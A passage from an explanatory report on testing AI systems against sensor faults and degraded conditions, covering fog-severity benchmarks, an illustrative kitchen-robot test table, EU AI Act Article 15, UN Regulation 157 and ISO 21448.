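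Which remedy worked also depended on the fault. Adversarial training reduced degradation on the two datasets where noise did the most harm, but increased it on the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings mattered most. Training on seven related but different faults helped on the traffic data. Windmann and colleagues injected only one fault at a time and left combinations to later work.

### What a severity level means

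Many benchmarks grade damage from 1 to 5, but the levels have no physical unit. Fauzan and Surya compared the loss of contrast to match the levels of the standard ImageNet-C fog test to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. Levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical because the software adds the same amount of fog at both and changes only its texture. Within a single level, the equivalent visibility varied at least sixfold between images. It fell steadily from level 1 to level 5 in only 52 percent of images.

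The average accuracy of the vision-language models varied by 2.2 percentage points across the five levels, but by 55.4 points across visibilities from 250 metres down to 2 metres. Passing level 5 therefore shows only that a model can handle light fog.

Windmann and colleagues caution that the same severity on their scale can represent physical faults of different sizes in different kinds of sensor. They also sample severities evenly from none to the maximum, which is convenient for comparing models but does not reflect how often each severity occurs in practice.

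Simulated faults are also usually cleaner than real ones. Liao and colleagues represent a missing sensor with zeros, but a failing camera may flicker, send half a frame or recover for a second. Windmann and colleagues say developers need to validate their results against faults recorded from the system they plan to use, and that benchmark scores cannot certify safety. A company can save the sensor data from every real fault and replay it through each new version of its software.

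### What a test report should contain

A useful report gives results against a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres or light in lux, and separates errors that the system noticed from those it did not. These are invented results for a kitchen robot:

| Light | Task completed | Stopped or asked for help | Unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux (a lit kitchen) | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 30 lux | 85% | 12% | 3% |
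| 3 lux | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.3 lux | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The robot is most dangerous at 3 lux, where it detects enough to keep working but too little to work correctly. A test with the lights only on and then off would miss this. Averaging the four unnoticed-error rates would also hide it, because the result is less than 8 percent.

The report should state the worst result and the combination of faults that caused it. It should also state how long the robot takes to return to normal once the light is back, and how often it returns too early. For a moving machine, the report should also describe faults in the machine's own equipment in physical units. Cui and colleagues, for example, give camera shifts in degrees, which a technician can measure on the real robot.

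### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general robustness requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and safety components in some regulated products. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Developers may, but need not, achieve this through redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. An explanatory recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when conditions leave set limits.

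Article 15 sets no minimum performance for systems operating in the dark or with a broken sensor. Developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not require that figure to cover degraded conditions. The Commission is responsible for encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling it under the old rules until the company significantly changes the design.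 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

The new regulation removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

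Article 15 covers systems, not the general-purpose models inside them. A company that builds a vision-language model into a high-risk product has to make the whole product robust, but the model's developer has no duty under this article to make the model work in fog. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of their training data, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models also have to evaluate them and meet cybersecurity requirements. None of these obligations sets a standard for answering questions about dark or missing images.

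### Rules for automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157 on automated driving, in force since 2021, is more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensing range and compensate, for example by slowing down or not switching on. After a failure, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt, though it may start at once if the failure is severe.

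At 25 m/s, a car travels 250 metres in those 10 seconds. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the car can keep driving with whatever still works, a stricter requirement than any in Article 15. The regulation does not cover supervised driver assistance, such as the Tesla software that NHTSA is investigating. The United States also does not apply UN vehicle regulations. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving.

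ISO 21448, a voluntary standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera dazzled by low sun may meet its specification and still miss a pedestrian. The standard requires manufacturers to identify conditions that could trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high, and test both known scenarios and ones they had not foreseen. They must also watch for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

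Neither document regulates general-purpose models as such, but if a carmaker uses one to drive, the model becomes part of the system that has to meet the requirements. Showing that the system meets them may be harder than with a narrower detector, because a general-purpose model can respond to almost anything in view, including the text on a billboard.

ISO 21448 also leaves broken components to another standard, ISO 26262, and attacks to a third, ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer could therefore assign fog, a dead radar and a jammed satellite signal to three separate teams. Each team could complete its tests without anyone testing a dead radar in fog, so the manufacturer needs to make one team responsible for testing combinations.
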